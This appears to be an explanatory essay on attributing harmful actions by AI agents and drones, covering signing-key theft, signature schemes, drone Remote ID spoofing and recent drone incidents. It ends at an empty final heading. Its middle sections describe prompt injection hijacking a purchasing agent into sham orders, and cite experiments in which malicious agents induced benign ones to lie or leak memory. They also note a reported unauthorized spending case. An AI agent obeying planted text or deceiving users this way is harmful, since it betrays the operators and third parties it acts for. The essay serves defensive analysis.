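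Stuxnet shows why issuers tend to leave old signatures valid when they revoke a certificate. Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2* called recalling Realtek's certificate unfeasible because a huge amount of the company's software would have stopped working. When Verisign did revoke it, existing Realtek drivers kept working, which protected people who owned Realtek hardware, but the signed Stuxnet driver also still loaded without a warning. In a dispute over an agent's conduct, the same policy would leave forged signatures valid as evidence against the victim of the key theft.

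### Making theft harder or easier to notice

Operators can keep a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data internally and is designed never to release the key. An intruder then can't copy purchaser-17's key to use later. But anyone who can send requests to the device can have it sign false orders while they have access. A skilled attacker with physical access might also extract the key, as researchers did with the attestation keys of server processors. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated key storage but accepts that hardware security modules may not be practical for the largest services.

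Frequent key replacement, which SPIFFE supports for agents, would have made Storm-0558's stolen key useless. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a major outage and had not automated the process, so the key still worked seven years after it was created. The Board suggests replacing such keys automatically, perhaps monthly. However, a thief who remains inside the system can steal each new key. Short-lived credentials for agents also don't help if the thief has the issuer's key, because the thief can make a new credential whenever the old one expires, as Storm-0558 could with its tokens.

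A forward-secure signature scheme prevents someone who steals a current private key from forging signatures for earlier periods. In a simple version, the operator generates a separate key pair for each day of the year and puts the 365 public keys in a Merkle tree, whose root the issuer certifies. The agent signs with each day's private key and erases it at midnight. With each order, it sends the day's public key and a short proof that the key is in the tree. More compact schemes keep a single public key and compute each private key from the previous one, as Schneier and Kelsey's logs do with their secret keys.

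The thief who arrives on day 1 finds no keys for earlier days, so they can't produce the backdated order in the table, even for a supplier that ignores timestamps. They do get the keys for every later day, including day 10. The scheme also depends on erasing old keys. A forgotten backup would give a thief those keys, and a dishonest operator could keep them to backdate its own records.

With threshold signing, any *k* of *n* parties can sign together, but fewer than *k* cannot. Suppose that purchaser-17's key is 7, that all sums keep only the remainder after division by 11, and that any two of three parties can sign. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and gives out these shares:

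- the operator gets 7 + 3 × 1 = 10
- the hosting company gets 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves 2
- an outside auditor gets 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which leaves 5.

Each share is the previous one plus the random number, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The operator and the hosting company could therefore subtract 10 from 2 to get the random number, 3, and subtract that from 10 to get the key. The operator alone learns nothing about the key from its share of 10, because every possible key would give that share with some random number. In actual threshold signing, each party uses its share to compute part of the signature, and the parties combine these parts without ever assembling the key.

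An impostor now needs *k* shares, while any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block the agent by refusing to sign. Both numbers are two in this example. Raising *k* makes framing harder but obstruction easier. Separate shares help little if one administrator can reach all of them. They also help little if the auditor's software approves whatever the agent sends, because an intruder who controls the agent can then get a signature by requesting one. Many threshold schemes also produce the same signature whichever parties take part, so a victim of collusion can't tell who helped.

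Public logs let an owner discover misuse sooner. Suppliers could agree to accept an order from purchaser-17 only if its hash appears in a tamper-evident log. An operator that checks the log every evening would then see the forged order on day 10 and could revoke the key about three weeks earlier than in the example. The operator would still have to deal with that first forgery, and an impostor could place orders on a weekend when nobody was checking. The log also doesn't help with any supplier that accepts unlogged orders.

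Google records each of its own credentials in a private database when issuing it and can reject any that isn't there. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends this to other cloud companies, since the forged Microsoft tokens would have failed such a check. The Board adds that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider to identify their users.

### False claims of theft

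A guilty operator can exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose purchaser-17 really ordered 1,000 pallets on day 10, and the operator regrets it because the price of timber has fallen. On day 30 the operator claims that a thief had the key. It could make this more believable by posting the private key on a public website, where anyone could use it to sign as the agent. But if the order has an outside timestamp from day 10, when the key wasn't yet public, the operator would also have to claim that someone had secretly copied the key before then.

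Observers could hold the operator responsible for every signature timestamped before it reported the key stolen. This gives the operator a reason to guard the key and report a loss quickly, and it prevents the operator from disowning earlier signatures by claiming theft later. But an innocent operator would be blamed for everything the thief signed before the report. If accusers instead had to prove that the operator itself had signed, a guilty operator could usually escape blame, because a thief's signature would look identical to its own.

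Who carries the burden of proof should depend on the consequences. If the supplier shipped the pallets in good faith, somebody has to bear the loss, and it is fair to start with the party responsible for the key. A sanction for deliberately breaking a rule is different, because it assumes the operator meant to break it. In that case, a signature should count as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, and the operator must have a real chance to give one.

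That explanation shouldn't have to include how the theft happened. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how its key had been stolen when the review appeared, nine months after the intrusion. In September 2023 it had published a probable cause, a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft couldn't have met a rule that required victims to explain the theft, and such a rule would have encouraged others to guess.

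Microsoft could still say that the tokens had not come from its identity system. An operator might similarly show that a disputed order is missing from its complete record of signatures, which an outside party had checkpointed before the dispute. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants cloud companies to log all access to their private keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. Such logs would help victims prove a claim of theft and observers test it.

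Observers can also hold the operator to the date it gives for the theft. If it says day 1, its genuine order from day 20 becomes doubtful too, as does any other deal from that month that it hoped to enforce. A guilty operator would prefer to claim a theft that affected only the 1,000 pallets. A report made before anyone complained deserves more weight than one made afterwards, though an honest victim may learn of the theft only from the complaint.

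### Forgery without theft

An impostor can sometimes forge a signature without obtaining a private key. The makers of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, forged a certificate by exploiting MD5, an old hash function. A signature covers the hash of a document, so if an attacker can construct a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same hash, an issuer's signature on the first is also valid for the second. Zhao and colleagues consider this attack largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. An issuer whose signature was forged this way would have been wrong to assume that its key had leaked.

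Fail-stop signatures give the supposed signer a way to prove this kind of forgery. They rely on a public key that fits many private keys. In a toy version that can sign only one message, purchaser-17 picks the private numbers 3 and 4. It computes 2³ × 9⁴ = 52,488, divides by 23, and publishes the remainder, 2, as the public key for the message "order 10 pallets". To sign, it reveals 3 and 4, and the supplier repeats the calculation.

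Now suppose the agent has signed nothing, but a forger with enormous computing power works backwards from the public key and presents the numbers 7 and 1. They pass the check, because 2⁷ × 9 is 1,152, which also leaves 2. But eleven pairs fit this public key, and the forger can't tell which one the agent chose. The agent responds by revealing its own pair, 3 and 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody should be able to find two pairs for one public key, so a second pair proves that someone has broken the scheme, and everyone then stops using it, which explains the name.

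The proof works because a forger has only a tiny chance of guessing the agent's own pair. But a thief who copies the private key presents the same pair, 3 and 4, so the agent has nothing different to show. The scheme is also inconvenient, since an agent needs fresh private numbers as it signs more messages. It protects suppliers less well than signers, because an operator that could break the scheme could make a second pair and pass off its own signature as a forgery.

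A large quantum computer, the most discussed way of breaking today's signatures, could calculate private keys from public ones for RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. No machine publicly known in 2026 can do this at realistic key sizes. A mathematical shortcut, perhaps found with AI's help, could have the same effect on ordinary computers, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one for these schemes. Either breakthrough might stay secret for a while. Microsoft's 46 hypotheses included an adversary with a quantum computer, because a token signed with a calculated key would look the same as one signed with a stolen key.

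A break would also affect old evidence. Someone who calculated purchaser-17's private key in 2036 could sign an order for 1,000 pallets and date it 3 June 2026. The forger would need only the public key from an old certificate, so the forgery would work even if the operator had kept the private key secure and erased it years before. Switching to a quantum-resistant scheme such as Dilithium protects new orders but not those signed with the old key.

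A timestamp from 2026 would separate real orders from later forgeries, but the timestamping authority may have used a signature scheme with the same weakness. Anyone relying on the evidence therefore needs to get a new timestamp before that scheme is broken, using a stronger scheme and covering the order, its signature and the old timestamp. Merkle checkpoints are more durable if several parties have kept copies, because hash functions such as SHA-256 are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. If purchaser-17's orders all went into a log in 2026 and the supplier still has that year's final checkpoint, an order forged in 2036 will have no valid inclusion proof.

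## Hijacked agents and intermediaries

If a thief copies a firm's signing key, the firm can point to its own signing record, which doesn't contain the thief's orders. That defense fails if someone deceived the firm's agent into signing the orders. The signatures are then genuine and the log is complete, but the blame still falls on the wrong party.

Suppose a rival wants a timber marketplace to ban the firm that runs the agent purchaser-17. The rival arranges for 40 sellers to receive orders of £1,800 each that nobody intends to pay for. Each order is within the agent's £2,000 limit, and no seller can see the other sellers' orders. The rival can arrange these orders in four ways without stealing a key.

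| Method | Chain | What the records show | Who appears responsible | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Firm → purchaser-17 → sellers | Purchaser-17's signed orders and a valid permission | The firm | Planted text on a page the agent read |
| Passed-on request | Rival → broker's agent → purchaser-17 → sellers | The same orders, and perhaps a request from the broker | The firm or the broker | Made the original request |
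| Front | Rival → shell company → rented agent → sellers | A valid contract and signatures in the shell company's name | The shell company and anyone its paperwork names | Set up and paid the shell company |
| Copied model | Rival → its own copy of the model → sellers | Orders from an unfamiliar account, in purchaser-17's style | The firm or the model's developer | Ran the copy |

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

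Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the page it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Purchaser-17 might open a product page to check a price and read a passage, invisible to human visitors, with instructions to order from every seller on the marketplace. The harness would sign the orders as usual, and attestation would not detect the hijacking.

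These orders look deliberate in an ordinary log, which records the orders and the permission but often not the page. An investigator has to consider at least two other explanations. The firm may have wanted the orders, or the agent may have made a mistake on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a reported case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without authorization.

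Finding the hidden text doesn't show who wrote it. If it was in a customer review, the seller whose page displayed the review may be innocent too, and a firm that accuses the seller could be making a second false accusation.

### Laundered attribution

An agent can also cause harm by carrying out an ordinary request from another agent without knowing where the request began. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, explain that agents late in a chain lack information that earlier ones had and tend to assume that what they receive is valid. An attacker can use this to get an agent with extensive privileges to act for one with few. They drafted their catalogue of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often.

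*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on networks in which each agent does part of a task and chooses who gets the rest, so nobody sees the whole path. Teams of four agents worked on problems that no single agent had enough information to solve, and one randomly chosen agent in each team was malicious. That agent could launder attribution by arranging for a benign agent to deliver the harm.

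In the most direct version of the attack, the malicious agent told a benign one to give the user a wrong answer. Laws and colleagues counted only runs that reached the malicious agent, on tasks the team of agents had solved without an attack. The attack succeeded in 86% of these runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 91% with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. The 91% figure comes from only about 22 runs, because the Qwen teams succeeded in just 38 of 100 attempts without an attack. Some attacks failed because the benign agent recognised the falsehood and answered correctly. When an attack worked, a user who saw only the final message would have blamed the agent that sent it.

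Passing a false intermediate result to the next agent was less reliable, at 46% and 86%, but better disguised. Other attacks raised the number of tokens the team processed by up to 7.7 times and the running time by up to 3.2 times, and the operators of benign agents could have to pay for the extra usage. In another attack, the malicious agent asked a benign one about its past work and recovered up to 94% of the relevant entries in its memory. A log of disclosures would appear to show the benign agent as the source of the leak.

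The defense is a signed record that travels with the task. The user signs the original request, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs a message containing its result, the work it is passing on, the next agent's identity and a hash of the previous message. The cryptography takes negligible time compared with the model calls. An auditor checks the signatures and hashes, then gives a language model a summary of the steps and asks it to name the malicious agent.

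With this record, the auditor named the right agent in 99% of the runs in which a benign agent had been told to lie. Across 13 types of attack, its suspects included the culprit 98% of the time on average. Its precision, which falls when it names extra suspects, was lower, at 83%, mainly because a failed check between two agents implicates both, even though one is honest. When the attacker had passed on a false intermediate result, the auditor named the wrong agent in 17% of runs.

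These rates apply only when an attack has taken place. The auditor is told that exactly one agent is an adversary and that it must choose one even if none looks guilty. Given a record of four honest agents, it would have to accuse one of them, and Laws and colleagues report no test on such records. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On seven of the attacks, the auditor found the culprit 96% of the time with the new instructions, compared with 64% with instructions adapted from earlier research on accidental failures. A marketplace could use such an auditor to narrow an investigation, but its answer is not evidence that anyone broke a rule.

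Laws and colleagues also count an agent hijacked by prompt injection as malicious. Their record contains the tasks and results that agents exchange, but not the web pages that agents read. If purchaser-17 had followed instructions hidden in a web page, the auditor would correctly identify it as malicious under this definition, but could not use the record to trace the instructions to the rival.

### Front operators and copied models

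If the rival hires the agent through a shell company, investigators may have an unbroken chain of signatures that starts with the wrong party. The shell company really did hire the agent, just as the straw principals expected in China's identity system would really have registered their agents. The rival could also choose a shell company that seems connected to its target, for instance by appointing a former employee of purchaser-17's firm as director.

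A bill in the US House of Representatives would have the federal agency NIST write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", in the words of its sponsor Josh Gottheimer, quoted in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organizations. If an agent was run through a shell company, even a company that followed the standards would learn only the shell company's name unless somebody also checked who owned and paid it.

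Attackers already use other companies' models. A letter from two US senators, published by Senator Hassan's office, describes an intrusion in which a hostile group got Anthropic's model Claude to map a victim's network and identify its most valuable systems. Cybersecurity Dive describes the group as linked to China. A victim who recognised Claude's style still wouldn't have known who was using it. Anthropic could search its records for the account, but if the group had opened it through a front, the records would identify only the front.

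Someone running their own copy of a model doesn't need an account with its developer, so there is no account to trace. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on their own hardware. 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, that this makes oversight harder and that users can remove the safeguards. Someone who stole a private model's weights could do the same. The developer never receives the requests, so it has no log that could clear it or identify the person running the copy. Purchaser-17's firm is in a better position because the copy can't sign with the firm's key. The sellers could connect the orders to the firm only by their similar style.

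### Recording inputs and keeping the chain

The most useful addition for a hijacked agent is a record of what it read before it acted. If the harness saves the product page along with the order, an investigator can find the hidden passage and rerun the agent with and without it to test whether it mattered. One rerun proves little because a language model's output varies. But if the agent places the sham orders in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the passage is very probably the cause. The firm could have invented the page afterwards, so the copy is more convincing if, before the dispute, an outside party stored it or witnesses signed its hash.

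Signing instructions at their source helps with intermediaries. If the rival had to sign its request to the broker, and the broker's agent had to forward that signature, purchaser-17 would know who wanted the timber and could refuse. The firm can also sign its own instructions and have the harness reject any order that doesn't match one. Text on a web page has no such signature, so it couldn't authorize an order. But a loosely worded instruction from the firm would still cover many of a hijacked agent's orders.

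Each agent should pass on the whole delegation chain, with every link signed, as in the record that Laws and colleagues designed. A dishonest broker then can't remove the rival's request from the middle without breaking the next hash. A commercial drawback is that every seller would learn who the broker's clients are. The broker could instead send a hash of the client's identity and reveal the name only in a dispute, but it would have to keep a record of the name.

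The fourth remedy, separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, prevents some hijackings. Laws and colleagues describe defenses that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Purchaser-17 might commit to comparing three sellers and ordering 10 pallets from the cheapest. A hidden passage could then no longer add 39 orders, although a false price could still send the one order to the wrong seller. These defenses rely on a trusted central controller, which a network of independently run agents doesn't have.

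Investigators can use all of these records to trace an action only as far back as the first party that keeps none. If a broker doesn't know who made a request, they can trace the orders to the broker and no further. Observers could hold the broker responsible by default, which would encourage brokers to identify their clients. But it would also give impostors a reason to work through honest brokers with poor records, who would then be blamed.

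### Whether an operator should answer for its key

One view is that an operator should answer for whatever its key signs. A seller can check the signature but can't inspect the agent's inputs or the operator's intentions. The operator chose the agent, gave it a budget and can limit what it reads. American commercial law already tends to support this view, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, software can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. A tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

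The opposing view holds operators responsible only for what they authorized or could have prevented. It has more support where the consequence is punishment. Experts at a panel described in Keith's *Panel* (2026) warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. They also thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). California's Assembly Bill 316 takes a middle position. Companies can't escape liability by blaming the AI, but they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility (Minnesota Lawyer, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

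Congress may place more liability for hacking by AI agents on their operators and developers. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

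An operator's liability for a hijacked agent depends largely on what the bill requires the operator to know. Under MeriTalk's wording, knowing that one is running the agent might be enough, so the operator could be liable. 葉 describes a narrower rule, in which the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, so a firm deceived by hidden text would normally not be liable. The bill concerns hacking, so the sham timber orders would fall under other law in either case.

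Vendors use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause divides losses between the provider and the customer, so a timber seller who never agreed to it can still try to sue either. The clause is poorly suited to prompt injection, because the customer can set a spending limit but usually can't retrain the model to resist hidden instructions.

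### What strict liability does to an impostor's incentives

Strict liability makes the operator liable for its key's signatures even if it did nothing wrong. This changes how an impostor weighs the gains and risks of staging a violation. Suppose a ban on purchaser-17's firm is worth £10,000 to the rival, planting the hidden text costs £500, and the penalty for getting caught is £20,000.

If the marketplace has to examine what the firm authorized, it will often find the hidden text. Say it blames the firm 30% of the time and catches the rival 20%. The rival can expect to gain £3,000 and lose £4,500, so the plan doesn't pay. Under strict liability, the marketplace has little reason to look beyond the signature. If it blames the firm 90% of the time and catches the rival 5%, the expected gain rises to £9,000 and the expected loss falls to £1,500.

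Supporters of strict liability can reply that it would lead firms to protect their agents better. Better protection would make hijacking an agent more expensive, but in this example the rival would give up only if the cost exceeded £8,000.

Strict liability also gives sellers a reason to cheat. A seller who is sure of payment for any signed order could hide an instruction on its product page that makes the agent order 10 pallets the firm did not want. The rule therefore needs an exception for claimants whose own material misled the agent, and the firm could use that exception only if it had recorded the page.

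A rule based on fault has the opposite weakness, because an operator that regretted an order could plant hidden text itself, have its agent read it, and present the recording as proof of a hijacking. The recording would be genuine, so the seller would need evidence of who wrote the text.

The better starting point for compensation is to hold the operator to orders within a signed limit that the seller could check, and let the operator recover the money from whoever planted the instruction. The marketplace would also have to keep a running total, since 40 sellers who each check a £2,000 limit separately would accept £72,000 of orders. A ban is harder to justify on a signature alone, because a ban is what the rival was trying to get.

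## Actions in the physical world

The sham timber orders were messages, so a signature could cover the whole action. With a collision, a cut cable or a drone strike, an agent can sign only the command, and observers need sensors, wreckage or witnesses to connect that command to the damage.

### From command to damage

Suppose the firm behind purchaser-17 has a second agent that flies drones to inspect timber. One of the drones, D4, is due at the supplier's yard at 14:00. At 14:05 a drone hits the power cable above the yard, and the supplier blames D4.

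| Step | What someone can sign | What an impostor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Command: the agent sends D4 to the yard | The order | Steal the key or hijack the agent |
| Controller: D4's flight computer turns the order into motor settings | A log of orders, sensor readings and settings | Send D4 false satellite positions, so that it flies off course |
| Actuator: the motors turn the propellers | Readings from sensors on the motors | Insert false commands into D4's internal wiring |
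| Effect: a drone hits the cable | Nothing | Fly a different drone into the cable |
| Observation: a camera films the collision | The recording | Put D4's markings on the other drone |

The signed order is equally consistent with D4 hitting the cable and with D4 photographing the timber and flying home while another drone hit the cable. A motor reading that shows a sudden stop at 14:05 would be better evidence, but the firm controls D4's sensors and could have altered their output before it was signed.

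An impostor can also make the accused's own machine do the damage. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) describes attackers who forge satellite signals or alter road signs to mislead a vehicle without breaking into it. Other attackers send forged messages over the network linking the vehicle's internal computers, which can directly change its braking or steering. D4's log would then accurately record a collision that somebody else caused.

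### Remote ID

Observers on the ground usually identify a drone by radio. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location under its rule *Remote identification of unmanned aircraft* (2021). *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists the required contents as a serial number or session ID, the positions and altitudes of the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time, and any emergency, but not a signature.

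The operating rules don't require authentication either. The August 2026 text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires a drone to broadcast from takeoff to shutdown and to land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. The drone's registration must include its serial number, so police can look up the owner of a serial number they receive, but they can't tell whether that owner's drone sent it. As with an API key, using the number reveals it to anyone listening. An impostor can record D4's number and broadcast it from another drone or from a transmitter on the ground.

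False broadcasts can also cause accidents, because small drones often can't detect nearby aircraft and may rely on Remote ID to avoid them. If an impostor broadcasts the position of a nonexistent aircraft in D4's path, D4 may swerve into the cable. This resembles prompt injection, and the firm needs a similar defense based on a record of the broadcasts D4 received before it turned. *TBRD* (2025) tested false, replayed and relayed broadcasts in a simulation of four drones and found that these broadcasts could disrupt coordinated flight. A simulation shows what happens when drones act on false messages, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed outdoors.

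Receivers can check a claimed position against the strength of the signal. The difficulty is that a weak signal could come from a distant drone or a low-powered transmitter nearby, a problem that *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) addresses. Comparing two receivers removes the unknown power. In open air, the difference between their readings, in decibels, is

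20 × log₁₀(*d*₂ / *d*₁),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their distances from the transmitter. If the broadcast puts D4 100 metres from one receiver and 200 from the other, the first reading should be about 6 decibels higher, whatever the power. Equal readings would suggest that the transmitter was somewhere else. Buildings and antenna angles distort real readings, however, and an impostor who flies a transmitter to the claimed position will pass the test.

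Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which doesn't authenticate either. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Crews also falsify their own positions, for instance to hide visits to ports under sanctions, so AIS is open to repudiation as well as framing.

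### Signed drone broadcasts

The IETF's Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) adds signatures to Remote ID. Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024), in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, specify the signed messages. D4 would use them as follows:

1. D4 generates a key pair. Its identifier, called a DRIP Entity Tag, is derived from a hash of the public key, so an impostor can't attach the same tag to a different key.
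2. A registry records the tag's owner and signs a statement linking the tag to the key.
3. In flight, D4 signs its position messages, either by attaching them to the signature or by signing a list of hashes of messages it has just sent. Each signature has a start time and an expiry time.
4. A police officer's phone checks the registry's statement, D4's signature, the times and any hashes.

The phone needs only occasional access to the registries, so according to Wiethuechter and colleagues it can check a drone on the spot without an internet connection. An impostor who copied D4's serial number would fail the check. But a signed message could still give a false position. A guilty firm could have D4 sign a position ten kilometres away while it flew over the yard.

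A valid broadcast can also mislead when every position in it is true. Someone could record D4's messages and resend them before they expire, making D4 seem to linger at the yard after it has left. Receivers can reject exact repeats, but only if they heard the originals. An impostor can also wait until D4 is over the yard and then fly another drone into the cable without broadcasting, so that receivers pick up only D4's genuine signature.

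The signing key can also move to another aircraft. US rules allow owners of drones without built-in Remote ID to attach a separate broadcast module. If such a module held D4's key, a thief could attach it to another drone. The signatures would correctly identify the module, but the observer would blame D4 for the other drone's actions. Building the key into the flight computer makes this harder.

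*TBRD* proposes a faster method, based on an existing protocol called TESLA. The drone tags each message with a secret key and reveals the key a little later. A receiver that already has the message can then check the tag, which nobody else could have made before the key was revealed. On Android phones' protected hardware, this method cut signing time from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds and halved authentication overhead compared with digital signatures.

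TESLA is faster than signatures and good enough for avoiding collisions, but it produces weaker evidence for assigning blame. Once the drone reveals a key, anyone can use it to tag a false message for the period that key covered, so a recording wouldn't convince a court a week later. The supplier would need an outside timestamp showing that the message existed before the key was revealed, which is difficult to get within a few seconds.

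### Drone incidents in 2025 and 2026

Operators of hostile drones have no reason to broadcast Remote ID, so officials usually work from sightings, radar and wreckage. The recent cases below involve suspected or military drones, and the reports don't attribute them to AI agents. Investigators would have similar evidence if an AI agent carried out an attack.

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after people reported objects in its airspace. Denmark's prime minister called the events the most serious hybrid attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure, without directly blaming anyone, and Russia denied involvement. The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* reports that after nine months, police could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones. They had witness statements and a few radar echoes that they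 couldn't explain, according to the Swedish news service Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade*. The Danish armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites in September 2025.

Driving a drone away can also leave investigators without evidence. In November 2026, US forces repelled about half a dozen drones at RAF Lakenheath, a British airbase. Neither British nor American personnel recovered any of them, though the Financial Times said Iran was suspected of a link, according to Al-Monitor's *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (2026).

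Wreckage may not be enough to establish where a drone came from. A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March 2026. Prosecutors considered whether it was a stray Ukrainian drone, consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned an examination. They closed the case in October because they couldn't reliably determine the drone's origin from the surviving parts, as Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports. They found no grounds to believe it was a deliberate attack on Estonia.

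On 1 March 2026, a drone struck RAF Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus. *Mister în jurul dronei Shahed care a lovit baza britanică din Cipru*, from the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro, reports that the British government identified the drone from recovered parts as an Iranian Shahed but said it was not launched from Iran. Britain's defence chief said an Iranian-aligned group had launched it from Lebanon. The wreckage also reportedly contained a Russian navigation system, according to Ivanyshyn's *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*. An observer would have blamed Iran based on the design alone, and might have blamed Russia based on the navigation system, but neither clue identifies who launched the drone or gave the order.

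The distinction between maker and user mattered again on 26 November, when a drone attack killed two Italian technicians at an air defence station in Kuwait. Kuwait and Italy blamed Iran. Iran denied involvement and offered a joint investigation, according to Khaleej Times' *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). The next day, Italy's foreign minister cited a Kuwaiti finding that the drone was made in Iran and noted that Iran's regional allies also have Iranian-made drones (*Italy says drone that killed two Italians in Kuwait*, 2026). The finding is therefore consistent with a strike by Iran, by an ally acting alone, or by someone using a captured drone.

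Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a false flag and suggested that Ukraine might be involved, in a briefing reported in IANS's *'False flag operation'* (2026). The report gives a supposed motive for Ukraine but no physical evidence. Iran's denial should be weighed against its statement earlier in November that it had targeted US drone and missile sites in Kuwait. Kuwait had asserted its right to self-defence on the day of the attack, before Italy disclosed where the drone was made.

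### Recorders in robots and vehicles

A machine's own recorder can supply some of the missing evidence linking a command to damage. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking and other controls around a crash. The data can show that a car didn't brake, but not whether its software failed to detect the obstacle or somebody had tampered with its sensors.

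In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorders in aircraft. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. If D4 had one, the firm could show that a false satellite signal had pushed the drone towards the cable.

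Recording decisions becomes more important when AI agents help to drive. Eslami and Yu consider a car in which one agent interprets the passenger's wishes, another proposes manoeuvres, and a fixed set of safety rules checks each proposal. Two of the 15 threats they analyse directly affect who gets blamed. In identity spoofing, an attacker impersonates the passenger or a trusted component. In repudiation and untraceability, incomplete logs make it unclear which agent gave an instruction or why. The safety rules don't catch either problem, because a forged instruction to drive somewhere can lead to a safe manoeuvre.

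Eslami and Yu rate each threat on a scale from 4 to 16. In a human-driven car with limited AI, they give untraceability a 5 and identity spoofing a 6, both low. They expect all the threats to become more serious when the car drives itself. These scores are their own judgments, not measurements of how often such attacks happen. Still, their analysis suggests that a recorder should save the messages between the agents, with proof of who sent each one, as well as the final movement.

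Like an agent's log, a recorder needs outside checkpoints, but these don't help if its sensor readings were false from the start. A crash may also destroy the recorder. Investigators can compare the recorder's data with evidence the operator doesn't control, such as footage from the yard's cameras or, after a road crash, data from the other car's recorder.

### Scarce machines and homemade copies

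Signed records are most useful where few machines could have done the damage. Suppose a container falls at a port with 12 remotely operated cranes. Each crane signs a record of its movements, and the port's cameras film them all. If the records and footage show that 11 cranes were elsewhere, the twelfth probably dropped the container, because nobody can bring in a thirteenth crane unnoticed. Satellites are similar, since few organisations can launch one and several countries track them. An investigator would still have to find out who was controlling the machine, but could rule out the other cranes and their operators.

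Authorities can create some of this scarcity by restricting access. Shortly after the airport closures, Denmark temporarily banned civilian drone flights to simplify security before an EU summit. During such a ban, a registered operator has a good defense if it has complete records showing that its drones stayed on the ground. The ban doesn't make the culprit easier to find, because someone willing to attack an airport will also ignore the ban and leave the transmitter off.

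This defense is weak against small drones because almost anyone can build one from common parts without registering it. An impostor could paint D4's serial number on a homemade drone, copy D4's unsigned broadcasts and crash the drone into the cable. The supplier would then have wreckage that appears to come from the firm.

The firm's best reply might be to produce the real D4 undamaged. If the registry had recorded a public key for D4's built-in hardware, an investigator could check that the drone still held the matching private key. This would show that the registered drone had survived and that the wreckage must come from another machine. The firm would still have to show that it didn't build the second drone itself, which is as difficult as showing that it never ran a hidden copy of purchaser-17. If an impostor stole D4 and crashed it, the firm couldn't make this reply at all.

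Governments can copy much larger weapons. The US LUCAS drone is an American version of Iran's Shahed-136, according to *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026). The Tribune's *Tehran alleges US, Israel using rebranded Shahed kamikaze drone copies* reports that in March 2026 an Iranian military spokesman accused the US and Israel of using LUCAS to frame Iran for attacks on neighbouring countries. The report contains no proof of this, but because the copy exists, a Shahed's shape is no longer enough to identify its maker.

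The spokesman also said that Iran issues a statement claiming responsibility for every target it attacks. Even if Iran had always done so, it could stay silent about the next attack, just as an agent that normally signs its actions can leave one unsigned.

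## Weighing attribution evidence before responding to a violation

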